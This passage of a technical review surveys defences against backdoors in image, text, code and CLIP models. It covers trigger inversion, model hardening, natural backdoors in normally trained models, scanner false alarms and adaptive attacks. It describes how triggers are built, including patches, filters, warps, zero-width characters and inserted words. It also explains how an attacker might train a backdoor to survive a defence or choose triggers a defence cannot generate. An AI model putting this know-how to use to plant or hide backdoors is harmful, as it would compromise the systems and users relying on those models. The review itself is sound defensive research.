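One of the 16 models has an ordinary patch backdoor rather than a pervasive one, because the clean-label attack stamps a 2 × 2 grid in the top left corner. DECK lowered the attack's success rate from 98.36% to 4.22%, so it can remove at least one small patch backdoor even though patches are out of scope. ANP lowered it to 4.46% on the same model.

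The baselines' poor results do not appear to be limited to Tao and colleagues' tests. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) describes an attack that plants triggers for five target classes at once. ANP did not remove them when given 1% of the training data. NAD, given 5%, reduced attack success but reduced clean accuracy even more.

Other triggers may also still work after a repair. When Abad and colleagues tested NAD on four CIFAR-10 models, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time afterward, about chance level for ten classes, but alternative perturbations still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. DECK's training loop searches for other triggers too, which should help, but the removal results for its 50 repaired models cannot confirm that because they cover only the original triggers.

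### False alarms from a backdoor scanner

Scanners may mistake natural backdoors for injected ones. In the fourth round of TrojAI, the leading scanner flagged 14 clean models as poisoned. After Tao and colleagues hardened those 14 with DECK, the scanner flagged none of them, and the models' average accuracy fell by only 0.10 points. The scanner still found as many of the poisoned models as before.

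The MOTH paper reports the same kind of test on the same round, but it started with 32 false alarms and ended with 6. Neither paper explains why the starting numbers differ, so the results do not show that DECK is better than MOTH for this purpose. The DECK test used a version of ABS as its scanner. ABS and DECK share several developers, so results with an unrelated scanner would be more convincing.

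Like MOTH, DECK hardened only models already known to be clean. Hardening a suspicious model before the scan would probably remove an injected backdoor along with the natural ones, which would make the model safer but destroy the evidence of tampering.

### An attacker who knows about DECK

Tao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which is one designed with the defence in mind. The attacker optimizes a trigger pattern and poisons the model with it while applying DECK, so the backdoor should survive when the defender applies DECK later. They tested this on one ResNet20 model for CIFAR-10, with two different proportions of poisoned data.

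| Share of data poisoned | Attack success, before and after DECK | Clean accuracy, before and after DECK |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.43%, 9.94% | 83.64%, 83.94% |
| 50% | 74.94%, 4.42% | 67.86%, 75.71% |

A clean model of this type reaches 91.52% accuracy, so even before any defense is applied, a buyer could notice from the poisoned model's lower accuracy that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues explain that poisoning has to bring other classes close to the target class while DECK pushes them apart, and that this conflict harms both accuracy and attack success.

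This is useful evidence against one strategy, but an attacker could instead choose a trigger that the generator is unlikely to produce. DECK's penalties discourage triggers that change the structure of the image or introduce abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and its decoder can only produce certain kinds of change. A trigger outside that range might survive training without being designed to resist it. The experiment did not test this, since it used an optimized pattern with a penalty on its size, not a warp or a style.

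### Evidence since 2022

All of DECK's results date from 2022 and come from the team that developed it. No independent test seems to have appeared by late 2026, so nobody outside that team has confirmed how well DECK works on other models, on larger datasets or against newer attacks.

The closest substitute is independent work on MOTH, which has the same training loop as DECK but a different search. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* found that MOTH left the backdoor in a digit classifier almost intact. MOTH weakened the backdoors in models for traffic signs and faces, but notably reduced their accuracy. The paper attributes the failure partly to MOTH's assumption that the trigger is static. DECK drops that assumption, but its search still needs one transformation that works on most images of a class, so a backdoor that responds to only some of the images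 in each class could be difficult for it.

*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, shares some authors with DECK. It says that model hardening "might remove inherent backdoors to some extent", which is more cautious than the claims of 2022.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives further grounds for caution. It examined 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 representative methods. A defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the setup, and performance on small datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. Over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and hardly any against an adaptive attacker. DECK compares fairly well on adaptive attacks, and it also reports running times and tests two clean-label attacks. Its choice of datasets is more typical.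 Outside TrojAI, nearly all of its measurements come from small images, and ten of the 16 removal tests use CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

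## The 2022 study of backdoors in normally trained image and text models

MOTH searches for patches and DECK for pervasive triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (November 2022), Tao and colleagues combined both kinds of search in one framework and applied it to models that nobody had poisoned. Using 20 published types of backdoor attack as a guide, they looked for similar backdoors that arise without an attacker. They compare these to security holes in ordinary software, many of which programmers create by mistake, though attackers can also plant them.

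They downloaded 56 normally trained models: 20 image classifiers for ImageNet, 20 for CIFAR-10, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. In 2024, Tao and colleagues published a version of the study titled *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, which calls these backdoors "inherent", leaves out the two program-analysis models and adds several tests.

### What counts as a backdoor

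The study's definition has four conditions. The model must classify clean inputs accurately, triggered inputs must land in the target class, one transformation must work on most inputs of the victim class, and a person must still see the original class. For a model $f$, a trigger $g$, a victim class $y_v$ and a target class $y_t$, this becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]&\le\eta\\
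\mathbb{E}_{x\in y_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)),y_t)\big]&\le\tau\\
\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f^{(h)}(g(x)),f^{(h)}(x))\big]&\le\gamma
\end{aligned}$$

where $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are small thresholds and $f^{(h)}$ stands for a person's judgement. The middle line covers two of the conditions, because it averages over the whole victim class with a single $g$. Nothing in the definition depends on how the backdoor arose.

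Nobody can compute $f^{(h)}$, so Tao and colleagues replace the last line with a limit on the size of the change:

$$\Phi\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big)\le\beta$$

The function $h$ converts an input into a representation, and $\Phi$ measures the distance between two representations. The space of these representations is called the regulation space. For a patch, this space is the space of images, and $\Phi$ counts the changed pixels. For a colour filter, $h$ can reduce an image to the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel, the measure that MOTH used for filters.

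A small distance does not guarantee that a person's answer stays the same. The clearest example is the composite attack, which combines two ordinary images and so has a limit of 50% of the pixels. If it covers half of a car photograph with half of an airplane, a person might reasonably answer "airplane".

### Four classes of image trigger

Tao and colleagues sort the image attacks by regulation space and by the distance measure used in it. The $L^0$ norm is the number of values changed, the $L^2$ norm is the straight-line distance, and the $L^\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value.

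| Class | Attacks | Template | Quantity under the limit $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: pixels, $L^0$ | Patch, dynamic, input-aware, composite | Mask and pattern | $\lVert m(x)\rVert_0$, the number of masked pixels |
| II: pixels, $L^2$ | WaNet, invisible | Encoder and decoder | $\lVert g(x)-x\rVert_2$ |
| III: pixels, $L^\infty$ | Blend, reflection, SIG | Mask and pattern | $\lVert m(x)\rVert_\infty$, the largest mask value |
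| IV: features, $L^2$ | Filter, DFST | Encoder and decoder | $\lVert h(g(x))-h(x)\rVert_2$ |

In the dynamic attack, a fixed function computes the trigger's pattern and position from each image, so both differ between images. The input-aware attack also varies the trigger's shape. The invisible attack uses a generative network to hide a short string, such as the number of the target class, in the image as faint noise. The reflection attack adds a second picture that looks like a reflection in a pane of glass.

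Two templates cover all eleven attacks. One is the patch formula with a mask and pattern that may depend on the input:

$$g_\theta(x)=(1-m_{\theta_1}(x))\odot x+m_{\theta_1}(x)\odot\delta_{\theta_2}(x)$$

If $m$ and $\delta$ are constants, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. If two small networks compute them from the image, the formula can express dynamic and input-aware triggers. The other template, used in DECK, is $\mathrm{Decoder}(\mathrm{conv}_\theta(\mathrm{Encoder}(x)))$.

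DECK tries to imitate Blend and SIG with its encoder and decoder. The November study instead models them with a mask and a pattern, which suits them better because the pattern can contain SIG's stripes directly and a maximum mask value of 0.2 stops any pixel from moving more than a fifth of the way towards the pattern.

### Three groups of text trigger

For text, the groups follow the level at which the attacker makes the change:

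- Character triggers replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets or insert characters that do not show on the screen. One attack draws on 24 zero-width characters and 31 control characters. The usual effect is that the model no longer recognises the word.
- Word triggers insert words or sentences. One attack, TrojanLM, has a language model write a sentence around the trigger words, so that "window" and "turn" arrive inside "This is a good window to turn things around."
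- Syntactic triggers respect grammar. Some swap words for rare synonyms, which turns "There is a fabric of complex ideas here" into "There ranks a linen of complex ideas here". Others paraphrase the whole sentence in a fixed structure or style.

The size of most of these triggers is the number of characters or words they change. This measure does not work for paraphrases, which can change every word. For those, Tao and colleagues suggest counting grammatical errors or measuring the sentence's fluency, but they do not test either.

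Tao and colleagues write a paraphrase as $\mathrm{Decoder}(\mathrm{Encoder}(x,q))$, where $q$ is the chosen style or sentence structure, and argue that a transformation layer could replace $q$. This is only an analogy so far. Their experiments search for trigger words, and in the 2024 version they leave the other groups to future work.

### Searching within a limit

The search for a trigger minimises

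$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in y_v}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(g_\theta(x)),y_t\big)+\lambda\,k\left(\frac{\Phi(h(g_\theta(x)),h(x))}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right]$$

The first term is small when the trigger works, and the second penalises the trigger's size. In the paper, $b$ can be any number greater than 1. With $k=1$ and $b=10$, for example, a trigger at half the limit has a penalty of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. The penalty is 1 at the limit, about 2.6 at 1.1 times the limit, and 1,024 at twice the limit.

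This penalty barely changes with trigger size until the trigger nears the limit, where it rises steeply. Neural Cleanse's penalty grows in proportion to the size of the mask, so shrinking the trigger always lowers it. Here, shrinking a trigger that is already at half the limit lowers the penalty very little, so the search can concentrate on fooling the model. This suits the study's aim of finding out whether a working trigger exists that is no larger than the published attack's.

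The searches used 300 images for each ImageNet model and 100 for each CIFAR-10 model. Dynamic and input-aware triggers needed 2,000 and 5,000 images, because the search must train networks that compute the mask and pattern. For each model, Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target classes with triggers meant for all images, and three to five random pairs of classes.

Words need a different method because they can't be changed in small steps. Tao and colleagues used two existing programs, PICCOLO and DBS. Both give each position in the trigger a weight for every word in the vocabulary, feed the model the weighted average of the word vectors, and adjust the weights by gradient descent. An average of 60% "tomatoes" and 40% "refreshing" is not a word, so the programs also push the weights towards 1 for one word and 0 for the rest. Forty reviews were enough to find a trigger for each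 of the sentiment models.

### What the searches found

The clearest image example is a patch for a VGG16 model from the official PyTorch collection. It covers about 22 × 22 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or 0.9%, and makes the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. A patch that an attacker had planted in another ImageNet model covered 4.6%. In a DenseNet-161 model, a dynamic trigger covering 6% of the image caused every cat to be classified as a bird.

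The table shows how well the natural versions of the attacks worked on the 20 CIFAR-10 models, with triggers meant for all images.

| Trigger | Average attack success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89%, 95.54% |
| Dynamic | 83.58% | 59.10%, 97.96% |
| Input-aware | 57.73% | 37.46%, 82.08% |
| Composite | 99.95% | 99.86%, 100.00% |
| WaNet | 31.50% | 18.90%, 46.38% |
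| Invisible | 95.53% | 73.45%, 99.60% |
| Blend | 86.39% | 61.34%, 99.91% |
| Reflection | 79.72% | 60.47%, 91.89% |
| SIG | 68.65% | 39.32%, 86.31% |
| Filter | 67.99% | 29.51%, 94.41% |
| DFST | 89.78% | 74.12%, 98.08% |

These rates look higher than they would for a typical attack, for two reasons. Each rate is the best among the target classes tried, so an attacker who needs a particular class may do worse. The rates are also measured on the whole test set, including the tenth of the images that already belong to the target class.

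WaNet is the exception. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural warping backdoors do not exist "in the wild", because such twists do not occur in real photographs. They may be right, but a failed search is weak evidence of absence. This one used a single convolutional layer to imitate a warp, and a better warp generator might find more.

The study found 315 natural backdoors in total. Three existing scanners, Neural Cleanse, ABS and DualTanh, found 24, 53 and 65 in the same models, all of them patches. The new framework found more mostly because it looks for more kinds of trigger. The paper does not break down the 315 by class of backdoor, so it is unclear how much better the framework is at finding patches, or how many of the 315 are composites that a person might also misclassify.

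Tao and colleagues also used the definition to predict a kind of trigger that was not on their list. They converted images into frequencies with the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), applied the mask and pattern there, and converted the result back:

$$g(x)=\mathrm{DFT}^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\mathrm{DFT}(x)+m\odot\delta\big)$$

Triggers of this form sent images to one chosen class 89.40% of the time on average in 20 CIFAR-10 models. The triggers look like raindrops or ripples on water. This is a fair test of the definition, but the trigger resembles earlier ones. The transform is linear, so $g(x)$ is a filtered copy of the image plus $\mathrm{DFT}^{-1}(m\odot\delta)$, which is the same pattern for every image. With a small mask, the result is close to Blend, and SIG's stripes are such a pattern with a single frequency.

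All 14 text models had triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. The word "tomatoes" changed one sentiment model's classification of 90% of the test reviews, in the paper's example from positive to negative. For an ALBERT model trained on IMDB film reviews, a one-word trigger worked 84.78% of the time. For news articles in four categories, triggers of two to six words worked over 90% of the time. Inserting five instructions fooled the two program-analysis models more than 80% of the time. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues studied such models in more depth and likewise attributed their backdoors to defects in the data or the training.

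### Where natural backdoors come from

Tao and colleagues argue that the training data is the main cause. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models of different designs and tried them on five others. Most still succeeded more than 70% of the time, although one feature-based trigger worked only about half the time on three of the models. Changing the training settings mattered less. A smaller batch size lowered attack success by around 20 percentage points, but the triggers generally still worked on about half the images or more.

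These results show that models trained on the same data share weaknesses. Every model in the comparison was trained on CIFAR-10, so the results can't show whether other data would produce different weaknesses. The 2024 version reports a test of three models, each trained on a random 80% subset of the data. Triggers made for one model succeed 81% to 96% of the time on the others, but any two subsets share about four-fifths of their images, so the test varies the data very little.

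Tao and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a different type of network, on CIFAR-10. A trigger that made the transformer label dogs as cats worked 80.40% of the time, and 72.40% when applied to a ResNet-50, but triggers made for the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, whereas the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. The data may explain triggers with recognisable features, but those that look like random pixels seem to depend heavily on the architecture.

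The most direct evidence about the role of training data comes from models that read program code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for words that occur unusually often with a particular output in the training set. Every trigger they examined contained at least one. They then deleted words from the triggers one at a time. In a code search model, one trigger raised irrelevant code to an average position 31% of the way down the results. Without the word "filename", which the training data associates with the target, the average position was 41%. Deleting other words made little difference. Yet the five most strongly associated words worked only slightly better as a trigger than five random words, so bias in the data only partly explains the triggers.

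### Backdoor or universal adversarial example?

Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are not universal adversarial perturbations, because such perturbations have no particular target class and are small additions to the pixels, which excludes patches, warps and composites. In 2024 they added an experiment with a method that certifies models against universal perturbations. The method could guarantee the correct answer for 41% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but for none of the images that carried a natural patch trigger.

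Neither reason is very strong. The 2024 version cites a paper on *targeted* universal perturbations. Researchers also study adversarial patches, which can completely change a small area of an image, and the 2022 study tests PatchCleanser, a defence against them. The certification experiment shows that a guarantee for small changes does not extend to large ones, which would be true whatever the larger change is called.

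Other researchers usually hold, as *CUBA* (2025) states, that a backdoor attack alters the model during training, while an adversarial attack leaves the model unchanged and acts only when someone uses it. By that standard, all 315 of the study's findings are adversarial attacks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) adds the practical difference that the backdoors it constructs work only for someone with a secret key, whereas anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring weakness.

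Chen and colleagues defend the name for a different reason. They argue that a universal perturbation is an artificial signal that need not resemble anything in the data, while a natural trigger consists of features that the model learned to rely on because the training data was biased. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) distinguishes its triggers from universal perturbations in a similar way. This distinction is more meaningful, but it does not fit all the triggers that these studies call natural. The transformer's cat-like trigger would qualify, but the ResNet-50's random pixels probably would not. One of Chen and colleagues' own triggers is the variable name `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, whose last word never occurs in the data set.

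Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data, planted triggers can't be distinguished from features that occur in it naturally. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 model more likely to answer "deer". Similarly, one text trigger in the 2022 study, "compelling refreshing refreshing", makes a model classify negative reviews as positive. These are words of praise, so a model that ignored them would classify reviews less accurately.

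On balance, most of the study's natural backdoors are universal adversarial examples with a chosen target and a looser limit on size. Whether they are called backdoors or adversarial examples matters when deciding if somebody tampered with a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that natural weaknesses can make a clean model look poisoned, as *EX-RAY* (2021) had found. The distinction matters much less for model hardening, because a generated sample that fools the model is useful whether its trigger resembles an attack or a perturbation, as long as the original label is still correct.

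### Hardening an image model

Defences designed for injected backdoors mostly failed on natural ones. STRIP, for example, blends a suspicious image with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. Its miss rate for patches was below 20% on only three of the 20 ImageNet models. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, left the patches as effective as before. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers use the same features as clean images, so there is nothing abnormal for these methods to detect or remove. Later detectors do better. Xie and colleagues built natural triggers that succeeded 99.2% of the time on CIFAR-10. Their detector ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one 92.3% of the time, compared with an average of 99.0% for injected backdoors.

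Ordinary adversarial training helped only partly. On ImageNet, the success rate of feature-based triggers fell to 20% in a model trained against small perturbations, and clean accuracy dropped by about five points to 70.43%. In a model trained against perturbations three times as large, a feature-based trigger worked 60% of the time.

Tao and colleagues therefore used MOTH's training loop with their own trigger search. They hardened two versions of one CIFAR-10 classifier, training one on patches generated with the mask-and-pattern template and the other on images from the encoder and decoder with the Class IV limit on features. They then ran new searches on the hardened models for six kinds of trigger.

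| | Original model | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| DFST | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Searching for new triggers is a stricter test than retrying the old ones because it lets an attacker adapt. Most encouragingly, training on plain patches also protected the model against dynamic triggers, which move and change from image to image. Protection extended much less from one class of trigger to another. Training on patches reduced the success of DFST triggers by only 17 points, and training on feature triggers reduced the success of patches by 13 points.

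Composite triggers still worked every time. Tao and colleagues suggest that these triggers do not rely on the superficial features that hardening removes. Labeling may also be a problem, because an image that is half car and half airplane has no single correct class.

The paper states that hardening reduces accuracy by less than 2%, but hardening against patches reduced it by 2.03 points. Hardening against feature triggers reduced it by 1.05 points. No model received both treatments, so the loss of accuracy from protecting against patches and filters together is unknown. The experiment omits Classes II and III, and all the results come from one classifier for small images. The 2022 paper nevertheless says that hardening can remove the backdoors it studied. The 2024 version's more cautious wording fits the table better, and it calls for new techniques against composites.

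Other work provides some evidence for natural patches. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) found natural triggers in clean models for digits, traffic signs and faces that worked 74% to 90% of the time, and reported success rates below 0.3% after repair.

### Hardening text models

Neither version of the study hardens a text model. The closest experiment is by Chen and colleagues, who searched code models for triggers made of variable and function names. They then built a small set of samples that break the link between each trigger and its target, and continued training the models on those samples. In three models that detect defects in code, average attack success fell from 37.4% to about 3%, and accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points.

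That result is weaker evidence than the image experiment because the researchers tested the repaired models with triggers they had already found. They warn that a trigger the search missed could still work almost as well as before. To find more varied triggers, they use a search that, whenever it stops improving, stores the best trigger, bans the words in it and starts again. In one defect-detection test, this raised the share of distinct words among all the trigger words found from 21% to 93%, with similar attack success. They did not retrain a model on the more varied set, so it remains untested whether the extra variety would protect a code model against triggers the search missed.

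## UNICORN and BTI-DBF: searching for triggers of unknown form

Most of the image defences described so far fix the form of the trigger before they search for it. Neural Cleanse and MOTH use a mask and a pattern, while DECK trains a small layer between a fixed encoder and decoder. A defender who does not know the attack may choose the wrong form. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for the form of the trigger as well as the trigger itself.

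### One formula for patches, filters and warps

UNICORN describes a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x}=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

The function $\phi$ converts an image $x$ from pixels into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts that representation back into the original image. The mask $m$ and pattern $t$ work as in the patch formula, except that they overwrite parts of the new representation instead of pixels.

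Wang and colleagues assign patches, filters and warps to different representations but do not write out $\phi$ for each. The following choices work:

- For a patch, $\phi$ leaves the image as it is, which gives the Neural Cleanse formula.
- For a simple colour filter, $\phi$ splits the image into the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel and a normalized image. The mask selects the means and standard deviations, and the pattern replaces them with fixed values. Putting the parts back together gives the formula that MOTH uses for filters.
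- For a warp, $\phi$ adds a grid of coordinates that records where each pixel comes from. In a clean image, every pixel comes from its own position. The pattern replaces this grid with a warped one, and $\phi^{-1}$ copies each pixel from its new source.

UNICORN's formula can express almost any trigger. For any transformation $g$, let $\phi$ attach the number 0 to the image, and let $\phi^{-1}$ return the image unchanged if the number is 0 and $g(x)$ if it is 1. A mask that covers only this number can then change it to 1, which applies $g$ to the image. The limits on what UNICORN can find must therefore come from its networks and constraints.

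### How UNICORN searches

UNICORN uses a network $P$ in place of $\phi$ and a network $Q$ in place of $\phi^{-1}$. Both are U-Nets, which are encoder–decoder networks with extra connections that carry fine detail past the compressed middle. The search trains $P$, $Q$, $m$ and $t$ together until the subject model assigns the triggered images to the target class. It has four constraints:

- $\|Q(P(x))-x\|<0.01$, so that the two networks reproduce a clean image. Otherwise they could change the image on their own, without using the mask.
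- The mask covers at most 10% of the representation.
- The structural similarity (SSIM) between the clean and triggered images is above 0.85.
- The activations that carry the backdoor determine the output regardless of the other activations.

The last constraint comes from an observation about backdoored models. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, Wang and colleagues kept the activations that responded most to the trigger and replaced the rest with activations from clean images. The model still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time.

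To use this in the search, they split the model at its last convolutional layer into a first part $h$ and a second part $g$. A second mask $m'$, limited to about 10% of the activations, selects those that should carry the backdoor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{dis}=\mathcal{L}\big(g(A_c,A_b),\,y_t\big)+\|m'\|,\qquad A_c=m'\odot h(\tilde{x}),\quad A_b=(1-m')\odot h(x')$$

Here $x'$ is a different clean image. For example, the search might combine a tenth of the activations from a dog image containing the trigger with nine tenths from a clean truck image, and the model should still choose the target class. The constraint requires the classification loss on such mixtures to be below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target class.

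In practice, each constraint becomes a penalty. Its weight is large while the search violates the constraint and drops to zero once the constraint is met.

### How well UNICORN's triggers work

Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using nine model architectures and ten clean images per class. The recovered triggers succeeded 95.60% of the time on average and at least 82% of the time in each of the 88 combinations. The table compares UNICORN with the best of four older methods, including Neural Cleanse, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

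| Planted trigger | Best of four older methods | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.57% | 99.61% |
| Blend | 91.74% | 99.74% |
| SIG | 91.32% | 99.17% |
| 1977 filter | 69.94% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 94.57% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 97.50% |
| WaNet | 64.86% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 60.18% | 99.33% |

As with DECK, the search may reach a high success rate by finding a natural backdoor instead of the attacker's trigger. A detection test provides better evidence. UNICORN flagged a model if any recovered trigger worked more than 90% of the time. It flagged 57 of 60 models with patch, filter or WaNet backdoors and only one of 20 clean models in each test. Its constraints therefore seem to exclude most natural triggers, at least in these models.

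Wang and colleagues also compared the activations that the recovered and planted triggers produced in an EfficientNet-B0 subject model. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction, was 0.88 for the patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for the 1977 filter and 0.69 for BppAttack. They give no figure for unrelated triggers that lead to the same class, so it is hard to judge how close these matches are. They acknowledge that a recovered trigger may differ from the planted one.

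On the same architecture, removing the fourth constraint reduced average success from 94.25% to 64.56%. An extra constraint cannot improve the best possible result on the images used in the search, but these success rates come from unseen images. Mixing activations from different images probably helps the search find a trigger that works beyond its few examples.

UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. Its experiments cover detection and recovery but not removal, so they do not show whether retraining on the recovered triggers would repair a model.

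### BTI-DBF: starting from clean features

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether UNICORN could identify the attacker's target class. On CIFAR-10, it did so in 86% of trials with WaNet, but in 34% with BppAttack and 18% with the input-aware attack. In the UNICORN paper's own tests, its triggers for BppAttack had worked 99% of the time. Both results can be true if the search finds working triggers for several classes, because the defender then cannot tell which class the attacker chose.

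Xu and colleagues argue that a defender knows nothing about the backdoor but does have clean images. Their method, BTI-DBF, first finds the features that the model needs for clean images and then looks for changes in the remaining features. Let $S_a$ be the model's convolutional layers and $S_b$ the layers after them. The first step trains a mask $m$ over the features:

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

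The first term is small if the selected features are enough to classify the image correctly. The second rewards the mask if the remaining features lead to a wrong answer.

The second step trains a U-Net $G$ to change the image:

$$\min_G \sum_x \Big(\big\|(S_a(x)-S_a(G(x)))\odot m\big\|-\big\|(S_a(x)-S_a(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|\Big)$$

with a limit on the distance between $x$ and $G(x)$. Suppose a clean image has features (5, 3, 0) and the mask is (1, 1, 0). A generated image with features (5, 3, 8) scores 0 − 8 = −8. One with features (1, 3, 8) scores 4 − 8 = −4, which is worse because it also changes a feature that the model needs for clean images.

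Neither step uses a target class. The defender runs the generated images through the model and takes the most common prediction as the target, without searching separately for each class. On CIFAR-10 this took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time. BTI-DBF identified the correct target in 94% to 100% of trials for every attack on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

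BTI-DBF works best with features from the last convolutional layer. With features from two layers earlier, it identified the target of the input-aware attack in only 16% of trials. DECK worked better with early features because its decoder has to turn the altered features back into an image. BTI-DBF's generator produces the image directly and uses the features only to measure the change.

*BAN* (2024) points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask, so the mask can become all ones and classify every feature as clean. The second term of the generator's loss is then always zero, and the loss doesn't train the generator to change the image. *BAN* replaces this step with its own method of separating the features and reports that this fixes the problem.

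### Removing backdoors with BTI-DBF

To repair the model, Xu and colleagues train its weights $w$ on clean and generated images with correct labels:

$$\min_w\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}(f_w(x),y)+\mathcal{L}(f_w(G(x)),y)+\|S_a(x)-S_a(G(x))\|$$

The last term also pulls the features of each generated image towards those of the original. The defence then computes a new mask, updates the generator against the repaired model and trains again, for five rounds in total. It uses 5% of the clean training data.

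| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success before | After one round | After five rounds | Five rounds, without separating features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.88% | 21.54% | 1.36% | 35.08% |
| Blend | 97.31% | 31.79% | 7.92% | 18.58% |
| WaNet | 99.59% | 10.51% | 0.94% | 28.39% |
| Input-aware | 99.41% | 6.84% | 1.22% | 33.87% |
| Label-consistent | 88.83% | 1.31% | 4.51% | 16.50% |
| BppAttack | 99.99% | 42.31% | 5.02% | 84.44% |

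Other tables in the paper give 1.11% for the label-consistent attack after five rounds. One round often leaves part of the backdoor in place, probably because the model learns to resist the generated trigger but still responds to the attacker's. Repeating the search against the updated model removes most of what remains, as in the training loops of MOTH and DECK.

BTI-DBF reduced attack success to below 9% on all three datasets and lowered clean accuracy by at most 4.2 points. I-BAU, a defence without a trigger generator, also kept attack success below 10% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but on the ImageNet subset, attack success stayed above 95% for four of the five backdoors. On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes, BTI-DBF reduced attack success from 99.63% to 4.16% for a patch trigger and from 96.13% to 2.84% for WaNet.

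In one adaptive attack, Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored model so that the features outside the mask could also classify clean images correctly. BTI-DBF still reduced attack success from 99.98% to 0.78%. A face-recognition model whose trigger was an object that occurs naturally in photographs was harder to repair without damage. Removing the backdoor lowered its accuracy from 82.53% to 73.92%.

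Other work suggests that the main tests were fairly favourable. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) separates clean and backdoor features in a similar way and finds that WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack produce prominent backdoor features. Defences handled these attacks more easily than attacks with less prominent features, such as Narcissus.

*Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that adds a faint pattern to the whole image. BTI-DBF's generated images were spread almost evenly across the classes, so they did not reveal the target class. The paper suggests that the pattern overlaps too much with the clean content. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues removed a backdoor whose chessboard pattern also covered the whole image. That attack changed the labels of the poisoned images, which may have made its features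 easier to separate.

### InverTune: trigger inversion in CLIP

OpenAI trained the model CLIP to match images with captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a mushroom", so users can supply any list of classes, and a defender has no fixed list to search. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step defence for such models.

The first step finds one perturbation that makes the model misclassify many images, without aiming for a particular class. The class whose share of predictions rises most is the suspected target. For BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, the share of images classified as the true target, "mushroom", rose by 97 percentage points. For WaNet, the share for "mushroom" rose by 26.38 points and the share for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 25.99.

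Abad and colleagues tested backdoored ResNet-18 models with a separate perturbation for each image, and the target class was among the least common wrong answers. A perturbation that has to work on many images is more like a trigger, which may explain the difference.

The second step searches for a trigger with the ordinary mask-and-pattern formula. The loss rewards similarity between the triggered image and the target text, and penalises mask size and changes to the image and its features. The third step identifies the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger and trains only those neurons until their activations are similar with and without the trigger. Another loss term preserves the original matches between clean images and texts.

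Sun and colleagues tested the defence against six attacks on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. It reduced attack success on ImageNet from between 80% and 98% to about 1% or less. Against BadCLIP, attack success fell to 0.49%, compared with 17.78% for the best of four other defences, and clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. The defence also worked on three other image encoders, but accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell from 66.78% to 59.80%.

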